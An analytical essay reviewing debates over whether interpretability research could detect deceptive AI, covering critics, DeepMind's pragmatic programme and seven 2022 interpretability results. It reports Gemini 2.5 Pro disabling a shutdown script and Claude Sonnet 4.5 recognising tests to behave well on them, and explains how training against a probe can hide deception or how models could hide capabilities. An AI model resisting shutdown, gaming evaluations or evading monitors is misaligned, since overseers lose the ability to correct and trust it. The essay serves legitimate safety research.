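Segerie seems right on the question of which research to fund, because supporters of almost any new field could promise benefits nobody has thought of yet. Ngo's point works better against the demand that researchers commit to one use in advance. When Nanda later reviewed his list, he largely agreed with Ngo, and thought it better to have several possible uses in mind than to plan backwards from one specific and fragile theory.

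Researchers can have several uses in mind and still test each one. In July 2022, *How Interpretability Can Be Impactful* examined the mechanism and scale of most of Nanda's ideas and added reasons for doubt that applied to nearly all of them. Researchers can also make falsifiable predictions long before anyone knows what the work will be useful for.

### The pragmatic programme

Nanda's team now expects its research to pass tests of this kind. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. Ambitious work by the team and others had made less progress than the team had hoped, while newer models had begun to show behaviours that worry safety researchers. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then chooses a "proxy task", an experiment on current models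 that can show whether it is making progress.

Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had a very incomplete understanding of the model. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour, but it doubts that this happened.

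Here, work on a model's internals partly repaired another safety method, which is close to the reason Nanda's discussion group had put first in 2022. In a companion post, Google DeepMind lists similar uses, such as investigating whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or merely confused, and building low-compute monitors for dangerous actions. The team chose uses that do not need high-confidence explanations, because it considers interpretability poor at giving complete or precise ones. It would rather gather evidence about one suspicious incident than try to prove a whole model aligned, which means giving up the worst-case claims Hubinger wanted.

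The programme also gives up some of what made the field distinctive. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and tried different prompts. They concluded that the model was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once the prompt made the priority clear, the model always complied, and the researchers never needed to examine its activations. Google DeepMind says its new approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and it values the field's skills and habits partly because they transfer to other problems. That transfer is a real benefit of the earlier work, though not the one reverse-engineering was meant to produce.

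The team's own history is also relevant to the early review in the illustration. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another network's activations as a few features from a long learned list. In the first six months after the result that drew attention to the method, the team learned little about whether it would provide what they wanted. Scores for how accurately the autoencoders reproduced activations improved, but nobody knew what a given score implied, so a funder who relied on them for a review would have had little evidence for judging the work. The team learned far more from practical tasks, and it cut back its work on autoencoders.

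The team now recommends that researchers exploring out of curiosity set a time limit in advance, then look for a task that could confirm what they have found. Its own target is two weeks, but it expects the ideal length to vary. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years and is sceptical of long-term bets without clear milestones. Ngo objected in the comments that the most important breakthroughs seldom come with a theory of impact, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting the uses of their theories before inventing them. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights and thinks part of the field should pursue it. But it expects too many researchers to choose such work anyway, because they find it appealing.

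Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published four days later, defends the older goal of fully understanding networks. It argues that researchers are finding simpler circuits that match the network's behaviour more rigorously. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) takes a position between the two. It credits the pragmatists with grounding their work in real behaviour but argues that each side misses something.

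In a July 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Nanda told Wiblin that he had moved from expecting a low chance of a huge benefit to expecting a high chance of a medium one. Others have since proposed making a similar preference the standard for the whole field. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should judge an explanation by what it enables people to do as well as by how well it explains the model.

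## The case that the tools would come too late or would not help

The best-known sceptics in 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI risk group, expected powerful systems to develop hidden goals by default. They doubted that interpretability would be ready in time, or that it would help much if it was. Other people worried that it would make AI more capable, or that the researchers doing it had better uses for their time. These objections don't depend on one another. Soares held several of them and still wanted more interpretability research.

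### Could anyone understand a large model in time?

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, June 2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, includes several about interpretability. He wrote that people had no idea what was going on inside large networks, and that charts of where a transformer directs its attention didn't help show whether the model was planning to kill everyone. He also believed that the thoughts of a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were very likely so alien that they would not translate well into human terms even if people could see them.

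In December, Charlie Steiner's *Take 1* (2022) gave the more specific reason that networks "leak". Many parts of a network connect weakly to many other parts, and the network needs those weak connections to perform well. Steiner had recently attended a talk about a transformer in which the vast majority of attention heads had many weak connections. The speaker focused on the few with strong connections because those offered the best chance of an explanation.

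Steiner's example is InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which researchers had worked out how certain neurons detect curves. They might hope to go on from curves to the shapes of noses, and then to how the network tells dogs from cats. Steiner expected them to find plausible labels and circuits. But he thought that if they edited those circuits to make the network classify dogs as cats, the edit would be brittle, because some information would get through by routes they had left out.

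He thought auditing was possible, but that people would not do it by understanding a model in fine detail. He expected auditors to be best at catching the biggest and most obvious faults, and unable to guarantee anything about the many small computations underneath.

A reader who posts as Beren agreed that nobody would understand every circuit of a transformative model in time. But he thought that perhaps 20 per cent of the circuits account for 80 per cent of what the model does. In his view, deception would also have to involve large-scale coordination across the network, so researchers who understood the main circuits would have a good chance of noticing it. He also expected automated tools to narrow down where researchers had to look.

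Steiner replied that this depends on how one measures work. Researchers usually score a language model by how well it predicts text, in bits per word or word fragment, and much of the model's important reasoning may account for only the last hundredth of a bit. If a mechanism matters for only one word in 100,000, and leaving it out makes the prediction of that word 10 bits worse, the average score changes by only 0.0001 bits per word. An explanation that missed the mechanism completely would still look almost perfect, and a mechanism for misbehaving on rare occasions could easily be of this kind.

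Beren's reply therefore depends on the claim about large-scale coordination. That claim is plausible for a model that reasons at length about how to fool people, but in 2022 nobody had a deceptive model to test it on. Without that claim, Steiner's argument seems right about declaring a whole model safe. His argument is much weaker against narrower checks, which he recommended himself. He wanted developers to work out before training why they expected a model to be safe, then use interpretability to check the details their reasoning depended on. Nanda singled out this advice for praise, and Hubinger's precursor checking fits it well.

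John Wentworth, an independent researcher, had a different reply to Yudkowsky's point about alien concepts. He suspected that the structure of the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so even a very different mind would share many of ours. Soares discussed this idea in a July 2022 survey of the field's research plans. He thought it would solve a big part of the problem if true, but he did not believe it in the sense that mattered.

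Soares was especially worried about timing. He expected a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI system's general ability that its alignment would not survive. To illustrate how tools for reading a model's knowledge could fail after such a jump, he imagined scientists scanning mammals' brains throughout evolution. They decode the visual cortex and keep up as far as the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scanners are suddenly of little use for reading its thoughts about topology. If AI systems improve gradually, researchers can update their tools as they go. How much this worry counts therefore depends mostly on whether one expects the jump, and the interpretability results of 2022 could not settle whether it would happen.

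### What would people do with a warning?

Yudkowsky wrote that even if the tools revealed that a medium-strength system was planning to kill people, this knowledge would not enable anyone to build a stronger system without such plans. If DeepMind refused to run the system, he argued, Facebook's AI laboratory might destroy the world two years later instead.

Rohin Shah, first author of DeepMind's paper on goal misgeneralisation, had made a similar point in March, commenting on Nanda's list that auditing a trained model "does not have a great story for wins". He argued that if the audit finds nothing wrong, the model would have been fine without the audit. If it finds that the model is deadly, the developer holds the model back, but somebody else who lacks the tools, or the care to use them, takes the same approach and causes the catastrophe by accident.

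Shah thought an audit could help only if the developer used it to convince everyone else of the danger and so gain time. That requires people to be uncertain about the danger beforehand, the tools to produce evidence that persuades most of them, and the extra time to change the outcome. Using the tools during training requires only that they remove the deception. He therefore preferred using them in training if he had to choose, though he saw no reason why developers shouldn't do both.

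This preference depends on how likely each approach is to work. If, for illustration, each of Shah's three conditions has an independent 50 per cent chance of holding, an audit prevents the catastrophe in 12.5 per cent of the cases where deception would otherwise have led to one. Using the tools in training is then better if it removes deception more than 12.5 per cent of the time, and worse if it removes deception less often because the model usually learns to get past them. Shah acknowledged that the probabilities matter as well as the number of conditions.

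Steiner thought audits could not make up for a developer's lack of skill. A developer whose model fails can't just try again and hope for better luck, because the next model will probably have the same fault unless somebody understands what went wrong. He saw audits as quality control for developers who already had good reason to think they were doing well.

Another reader replied to Shah that a laboratory with a large lead would have time to fix its model, and that rivals would take seriously a laboratory's report that a particular way of training kept producing unsafe models. This seems a good reply to the claim that audits are useless, but it does not show that audits would be enough, because it relies on a lead or cooperation that developers may not have.

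In March 2023 Shah added a note saying that he had undersold auditing. If people know that a developer examines its models thoroughly, they may worry less that it will release something risky, and so feel less need to race it. He had no strong view on how such effects would play out. He added this benefit but did not withdraw his original argument.

Soares set the bar for a full solution much higher. He thought interpretability would solve the hard part of alignment only if:

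- the tools went on working on fairly difficult concepts after the sharp left turn;
- the AI system had a design that made it especially easy to aim at a concept of the developers' choosing; and
- the tools gave such a deep understanding of the system that developers could actually aim it.

He was sceptical of all three. He expected interpretability to help some other plan, which did not yet exist. But he also wrote that he "full-throatedly" endorsed more effort on it, and that tools which fell well short of this standard would still put people in a better position. Supporters who wanted the tools to detect misalignment rather than fix it could accept nearly everything he said.

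### Would training against the tools hide the problem?

Using the tools during training is meant to correct the misalignment that an audit can only detect. Yudkowsky objected to this too, arguing that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves its thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect.

Training against a simple probe could hide deception from the probe instead of removing it. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and the probe detects deception by measuring activity along one direction. The developers add a penalty to the training objective whenever that activity is high. Training can lower the penalty by removing the deception or by moving the same information into any of the 999 dimensions at right angles to the probe's direction, where the probe can't detect it, and it will tend to make whichever change is easier. If the information moves, later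 layers need only a small adjustment to keep using it.

Nanda's list already contained a partial reply. In the ambitious version of his proposal, the tool is good enough that training cannot game it. In the modest version, training can game the tool, but doing so is hard, so the penalty still pushes training towards honest models. The modest version makes sense if becoming honest is an easier change than gaming the tool. In 2022 nobody could measure which was easier in a large model, and Hubinger, who hoped for tools that would withstand training, saw almost no progress towards them. The objection therefore succeeds against any plan that relied on the tools then available, but it does not rule out better tools.

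Keeping the tools out of training avoids the direct problem, but using them to select models can bring it back. Suppose every model a developer trains is deceptive, and an audit has an independent 90 per cent chance of catching each one. If the developer trains a new model after each failure and releases the first that passes, the chance of releasing a deceptive model within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. Steiner's advice to understand the failure before trying again is a good answer, but following it takes more discipline than requiring a model to pass.

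Soares gave another reason the training loop might not be enough. An advanced AI system might learn a great deal after or outside the training that adjusts its weights, just as people owe much of their present ability to culture and textbooks rather than to their genes. Developers could then have no quick way to correct any problems they detected.

### Would understanding networks speed up AI development?

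Research that shows how networks work might also help people build more powerful ones. A reader of Nanda's list thought it would be bad for the machine learning field to understand its models better, because researchers would then run better experiments and find performance bottlenecks sooner. Soares wrote that "some grim part" of him expected interpretability to boost capabilities long before it was good enough for the problems he cared about. In the title of one post in his *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar* (2022), Steiner called tools for building friendly AI a legitimate strategy, but a dual-use one.

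The obvious reply was that AI had not advanced through this kind of understanding. The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes basically all progress in deep learning as empirical, often coming from crude tricks and intuition. If that is right, a few dozen people explaining small circuits were unlikely to speed up AI progress much. But the essay also concludes that alignment will probably come from tinkering. Supporters of interpretability who say that understanding contributes little to capabilities therefore have to explain why it would contribute more to safety.

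One possible explanation is that developers can see at once whether a trick improves a model's performance, but a deceptive model would look good whatever trick they tried, so they need understanding more to deal with deception. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie uses nearly the same fact to argue the opposite. He thinks insights will be easier to apply to capabilities because performance has clear measures and safety does not. He also cites Peter Barnett, a researcher who had doubted the danger and knew of only two papers in which interpretability had improved language models, both from one laboratory. Barnett became more concerned when he considered that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, which might lead developers to look elsewhere for insights.

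Given what people knew in 2022, the risk that interpretability research would advance capabilities was real but probably small, and it was more a reason to be careful about what to publish than a reason to stop. Soares later urged interpretability researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance capabilities. This has a drawback too, because newcomers can't learn from private work and rivals can't be reassured by it.

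### What else could the same people have done?

Even a useful research programme can be the wrong choice if its staff could do more good elsewhere. In 2022, people with the same skills had at least three serious alternatives.

**Adversarial training** means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training the model on them. Redwood Research tried this with a classifier that had to catch every passage in which somebody gets injured. According to Segerie's account, the project cut the share of injuries the classifier missed on ordinary test data about 800-fold, from 2.5 per cent to 0.003 per cent. But people using software to look for a passage that would fool it still needed only 26 minutes to find one, up from 13 before. Redwood had hoped to make this many orders of magnitude slower.

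That result matters for the comparison because a deceptive model is more like the deliberate search than the ordinary test data. The alternatives were also not fully separate from interpretability, since the most useful method for finding failures was a rewriting tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's output. Segerie calls the technique underwhelming, but it uses information from inside the model.

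Researchers could deliberately train models to have misaligned goals and study them, as in the auditing games that Hubinger recommended. Because they would know each model's goal in advance, they could test whether a detection method works and compare interpretability with simply questioning the same model. However, a planted goal may differ from one that arises on its own.

A developer can test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, without knowing the model's goals. The Alignment Research Center took up this work. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* praises it highly, but describes it as a way to buy time, not an attempt to solve the technical problem. A model that recognised the tests could also hide its capabilities.

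None of these was clearly better than interpretability at finding a deceptive model. Two rely on behaviour, and the third provides something to test detectors on but no detector. Even the people most pessimistic about the field's prospects did not think it was putting too much into interpretability. Soares complained that most research ignored the hard problems, but he made an exception for interpretability. Rob Bensinger, who helped him write the survey, thought understanding models was the field's main bottleneck.

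The objection is a stronger argument against putting one more researcher on explaining circuits than against the whole programme. Moving a few people from that work to building models with known faults would have slowed it only slightly, and testing the tools on those models would have shown much earlier whether they were getting closer to detecting anything. Without such tests, a funder had no good way to review progress early, and the chance to do so is what makes a long shot worth starting.

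### Two critiques from 2023

Stephen Casper's *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* judges the field by whether its tools are useful to engineers. In Segerie's summary, practitioners hardly used the tools in real applications, and researchers relied too much on human effort, rarely combined techniques, and favoured hand-picked results on toy problems. Casper blamed much of this on a lack of engineering rigour, and wanted people to judge all kinds of solution by the same standard. Segerie's own example is the filter that blocked forbidden images in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The filter simply measured how similar a picture's numerical representation was to those of banned concepts.

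This criticism is fair when applied to tools that their makers present as ready for use, but less so when applied to a young science, as Potts's reply to sceptics suggests. Segerie notes that methods had become more rigorous since Casper wrote, with more experiments that intervene on a network and fewer that only describe it.

Segerie's essay, published that August, is broader. Its most interesting argument about deception draws on a list of impressive results that Casper had compiled. In one, researchers took a network that generated pictures of churches, marked the trees in the pictures, found the units most responsible for them, and switched those units off, which made the trees disappear. In another, researchers found and removed neurons responsible for bias. Both methods begin with a fault that somebody can see, so Segerie argues that they can't be applied to deception, where the outputs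 look fine.

He is right that these methods need examples from somewhere, but he overstates the problem a little, because a model with a planted fault can supply them. He also quotes Hubinger's warning that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when researchers inspect it. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for a jungle, and a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for doing so.

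Segerie would rather prevent the problem. He expects the first human-level systems to need to write out their reasoning to make complicated plans, and thinks monitoring this text would be far easier than examining activations. He puts the chance that something like this holds at about 60 per cent; Fabien Roger, who proposed the idea, had put it at 20 per cent. If DeepMind ever announced that it had found deception in a model, Segerie would expect it to have done so with ordinary prompting.

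Hubinger answered that the alternatives are even harder. A model can deceive without legibly writing down that it is doing so, and training it not to write such things may just make it better at hiding them. This is Yudkowsky's objection to training against a detector, applied to written reasoning. The later cases of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are mixed evidence, since only the Claude case required work on the model's activations.

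Besides defending research without predictable uses, Ngo rejected Segerie's complaint that interpretability encourages people to build dangerous systems and then align them. In his view, developers get safety by design through understanding what goes on inside networks. Another reader objected that this runs two problems together, since physicists can understand how a superconductor works and still fail for decades to design one that a factory can mass-produce. Ngo did concede that, on Segerie's figures, junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, were about it. (One of the organisers explained that the projects were mainly there to teach engineering skills.)

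Shah defended the research as a way to create tools for other safety methods. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, each might criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. After an alarming incident, investigators might use them to find out whether the model had been deceptive or had only lacked a relevant fact. By then Shah was less excited about working out circuits by hand, and he liked practical tasks because a researcher who does not really understand the model will fail at them. Nanda largely agreed.

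Shah also pointed out that two of Segerie's objections, that the work could advance capabilities and that models could learn to trick the tools, apply to any technique for building aligned models. Segerie accepted much of this. He thought most alignment work mattered less than governance and coordination, and had chosen interpretability because it was a comparatively narrow target. To that extent his essay is a case against technical alignment research in general, and a funder who had already decided to support such research would have less reason to be persuaded by it.

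Very little of the argument needed hindsight. By the end of 2022, sceptics had written that people would not fully understand large models in time, that detecting a problem does not fix it, that training can defeat a detector, and that interpretability work might help capabilities, though this last point was still mostly a fear. Anyone could also have raised opportunity cost by then, but the evidence that beginners were crowding into interpretability and that industry had little use for its tools came mainly from 2023.

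Segerie has since written that some of his claims are now wrong. He now thinks interpretability is more feasible than he did before, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods that steer a model through its activations, but he stands by what he said about the field's priorities.

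## What interpretability could do by the end of 2022, and what detection required

Seven results from 2022, all on transformers, give a fair picture of what interpretability researchers could do when the sceptics were writing. Most of them explain how a network does one thing, such as recalling a fact or completing a repeated phrase. To catch a deceptive model, researchers would have had to identify a network's goal without knowing it beforehand.

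### Repeated phrases, stored facts and clearer neurons

A transformer predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied attention heads that complete repeated sequences. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs". One head stores, at "Dursley", the information that the previous word was "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, a second head, the induction head, finds that information and makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley". A model that has just acquired these heads therefore gets worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears.

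The Anthropic researchers wanted to know whether induction heads are the main reason that models predict better as they read further into a text. They measured this improvement as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped early in training from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, which means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period, when over 75 per cent of the final improvement appeared.

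Two experiments support a causal link. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the improvement. One-layer models normally can't form induction heads, because the mechanism needs two heads in sequence, but they improved too when the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough.

The study covers 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, but none of the ablations were on the six full-scale models, which had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The evidence for those models was mainly that the two changes happened together, in about 15 snapshots per model. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have been learning to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at once. Redwood Research later used causal scrubbing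 and found that the simple account was incomplete even in a small model.

Facts in a language model turned out to be easier to change than to locate. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues studied how the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They ran the model normally, then again with noise added to the name "Space Needle" so that the model was likely to get the city wrong. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one internal state at a time to its original value. If restoring a state brings back the answer "Seattle", that state helps to carry the fact.

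Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layers of neurons between the attention layers. Meng and colleagues therefore treated one of these layers as a lookup table, in which a pattern for the subject retrieves a pattern for the facts stored about it. They calculated a change to the weights that would make "Space Needle" retrieve "Paris" while changing other entries as little as possible.

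ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model, scored 89.2 out of 100 on GPT-2 XL and 91.5 on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The score combines whether the edit succeeds, whether it still holds when the prompt is reworded, and whether facts about similar subjects stay the same. Retraining GPT-2 XL on the new fact scored only 65.1, mainly because it changed too many facts about similar subjects. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. Each edit changed only one fact in one direction, so "the Space Needle is the landmark in Seattle" and "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needed separate edits.

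Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best in the middle layers, and took this to confirm that the facts were stored there. Hase and colleagues weakened that conclusion in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which found that the layers where tracing located a fact did not predict which layers were best for editing it. The edits still work, but their success is not good evidence of where a fact is stored. Similarly, an auditor who stopped a model from lying by changing one layer would not have shown that the lie originated there.

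Anthropic also tried to build models that would be easier to interpret. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) changed the function that computes each neuron's activation so that strong activations in a layer suppress weak ones, and trained models of up to about 50 billion parameters this way. Evaluators who did not know which kind of model a neuron came from found about 60 per cent of neurons easy to interpret in the new models, compared with about 35 per cent in ordinary models. The change caused little loss of performance.

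But Elhage and colleagues also found signs that the change made some features clearer by hiding others. This would be a serious drawback for an auditor, since the hidden features might be the important ones. Conjecture pointed out another limitation, that most networks in commercial use are not of this type.

### Three computations in detail

The smallest network has the most complete explanation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113 (so 100 + 20 gives 7). Its stated dimensions imply roughly 226,000 weights. The paper came out in January 2023, but Nanda and his co-author Tom Lieberum had described the work in 2022.

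The network treats numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock. It converts each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, called the frequency, that sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. It then combines the two inputs using the school formula

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching formula for the sine. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

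With one frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the error much larger. Removing everything except the five cut the error by 70 per cent, so the parts they had considered irrelevant were slightly harming the network's performance.

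They wanted to understand why such networks seem to learn suddenly. The network memorised its training examples early, but kept failing on new sums until about 9,400 passes through the training data. The researchers tested intermediate versions with only the five frequencies and found that the general method had started to form after about 1,400 passes. Of the seven results, this comes closest to what supporters of the bet wanted, because an internal measurement revealed something that the network's answers did not. But the researchers could make that measurement only after they had reverse-engineered the finished network, and they still had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

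Researchers can't assume that another network does the same sums in the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that changing the training settings produced different circuits, and looks for what those circuits have in common.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), mostly from Redwood Research, attempted something similar in a real language model, GPT-2 small. It is the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, with about 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads. They explained how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model almost always gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". They traced this to 26 attention heads, which together detect that "John" has occurred twice, direct attention away from it, and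 copy the remaining name.

They found the heads by working backwards from the output. At each step, they replaced one head's signal with its signal from a sentence with different names, and measured how much worse the prediction became. The whole model's average score for the right name over the wrong one was 3.56 on a logarithmic scale, or odds of about 35 to 1. When the other attention heads were fixed at their average activity, the 26 heads kept 87 per cent of that score, or odds of about 22 to 1.

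Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to find a weakness. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should make it choose wrongly more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John did not have this effect. The researchers admit that somebody could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit, but this is still a small case of using a model's internals to predict how it will fail.

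The researchers reported gaps in their own explanation. When they disabled the heads that copy the name, performance fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. They then removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether performance fell equally in both. It did when they chose the heads at random, but when they searched for combinations that would expose a difference, they found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole score. They also did not work out what the layers of neurons contributed.

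The third computation comes from Othello, a board game in which players capture their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer (about 25 million parameters, estimated from its dimensions) on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. A model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made almost no illegal predictions in those games, so it had not simply memorised sequences.

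Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network represents the state of the board. Linear probes, which look for a direction in the activations, got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks themselves, had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. They got about a quarter of squares wrong on an untrained network, so the low error rate depended on what the trained network had learned. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. The model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, which is evidence that it uses this representation.

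Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not represent the board in a simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the same network and found that it did. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Since the players alternate, the direction that means "black" on one turn means "white" on the next, so a single linear probe can't identify black discs on every turn. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes the new probing method as simple but powerful. The correction makes the network easier to interpret, but it shows that a capable team can miss a simple representation by looking for a slightly different property. Likewise, a probe's failure to find deception would be poor evidence that a model is honest.

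### A direction for truth

The last of the seven results, from December 2022, is the closest to lie detection. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to find the knowledge stored in a model even when its output is false. Their method used no labels showing which answers were true, because people may not know the truth on the questions that matter most.

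They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question, they gave the model one version with the answer "yes" and another with the answer "no". They then searched its activations for a direction that assigned consistent probabilities, p₁ and p₂, to the two versions. The search minimises

(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

where the first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. If the method gives both answers 0.5, the total is 0.25. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 0.01.

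Burns and colleagues tested six models, the largest with about 11 billion parameters, on ten sets of questions. On average, their method was about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. It also remained accurate when they prompted a model to give wrong answers, a kind of robustness an auditor would want.

Neither term in the formula measures truth, so a probe can get a perfect score without learning anything about the answers. Suppose half the questions end with the word "banana". A probe could give the "yes" version a probability of 1 whenever "banana" appears and 0 whenever it doesn't, and do the opposite for the "no" version. Both terms would then be zero, which is a perfect score.

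Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this works for any yes-or-no property of the questions. They also added irrelevant words to questions and found that the method often detected those words instead of the answers. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the original method removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, their wording, and relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge. A model's representation of what a particular person believes, or of what its trainers want to hear, could be more prominent than its own view. A deceptive model would need that sort of representation, so the method might fail on the models for which auditors most needed it.

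### What the researchers said the work was for

The table sets out the seven results with the purpose given in each work.

| Work | Largest model | What it explained | Main check | Key number | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | How models continue repeated patterns | Removing heads, in small models only | Over 75% of the improvement appears as the heads form | Confidence in the safety of networks |
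| Meng and colleagues | 6 billion | How models recall facts | Restoring states and editing weights | Editing scores of 89.2 and 91.5 | Understanding how models store knowledge |
| Elhage and colleagues | About 50 billion | What individual neurons respond to | Blind ratings of neurons | About 60% easy to interpret, up from 35% | Predictable and safe models |
| Nanda and colleagues | About 226,000 | Addition with remainders | Deleting frequencies | Error falls 70% with only five frequencies left | Understanding sudden changes in training |
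| Wang and colleagues | About 124 million | Choosing the right name in a sentence | Replacing signals from heads | 26 heads keep 87% of the score | Predicting behaviour and correcting errors |
| Li and colleagues | About 25 million | Tracking an Othello board | Probes and edits to activations | Probe error as low as 1.7% | Testing whether models do more than memorise statistics |
| Burns and colleagues | About 11 billion | Which answers a model represents as true | Accuracy on ten sets of questions | About 4 points better than asking | Finding what models know when their answers may be false |

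Only Olsson and colleagues discuss inner misalignment directly. They note that a model that learns from the text in its context can change its behaviour without any change to its weights, which might allow a hidden optimiser to operate. They report seeing no evidence of one, but this is weak reassurance because their experiments looked for induction heads, and they could show only in small models that these heads account for most of the learning from context.

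Burns and colleagues address a symptom of deception, in which a model gives false answers even though it represents the true ones. But a model might also do this because it imitates people's mistakes, or because its trainers rewarded answers that sounded right. Their method would be useful in all these cases but would not identify which one applied.

None of the other five gives detecting deception or hidden goals as a purpose. Nanda and colleagues mention reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the measure its trainers reward, as an example of dangerous behaviour that can appear suddenly. Wang and colleagues mention safe deployment in general terms. Li and colleagues were contributing to a debate about whether language models understand anything. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, supported three of the four researchers behind the fact-editing study through an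 AI alignment grant, but the study presents the work as a way to understand and correct models.

The researchers may still have cared about deception, since not everyone would explain that motive in a machine learning conference paper. But a donor who read all seven works looking for a way to detect deceptive models would have found one that came close to testing for dishonesty and none that looked for a hidden goal.

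### How far this was from checking a whole model

In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, about 4,400 times as many as GPT-2 small and about 2.4 million times as many as the addition network. Some of the other results came from larger models. PaLM was about 90 times the size of GPT-J, 40 times the size of the largest model in the induction-head study and 11 times the size of the largest model with softmax linear units.

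Model size alone is a misleading measure of the field's progress, because explanations were shallower for larger models. Researchers could write down an almost complete algorithm for a network with 226,000 weights. At 124 million parameters, they could explain how the model handled one type of sentence, and knew that the explanation had gaps. At 13 billion, they had a plausible mechanism but no ablations to confirm it, and at 50 billion they had labels for single neurons. Nobody had a detailed explanation, tested by intervention, of even one complete behaviour in a model close in size to the largest of the time.

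Better tools might have closed this gap. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models would require automation. Conjecture expected that researchers might soon automate some of the work, beginning with labels for neurons. But the explanation of the smaller model did not carry over directly to GPT-2 medium, the next model up. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at it, they found that some of the important heads did not attend to the names at all.

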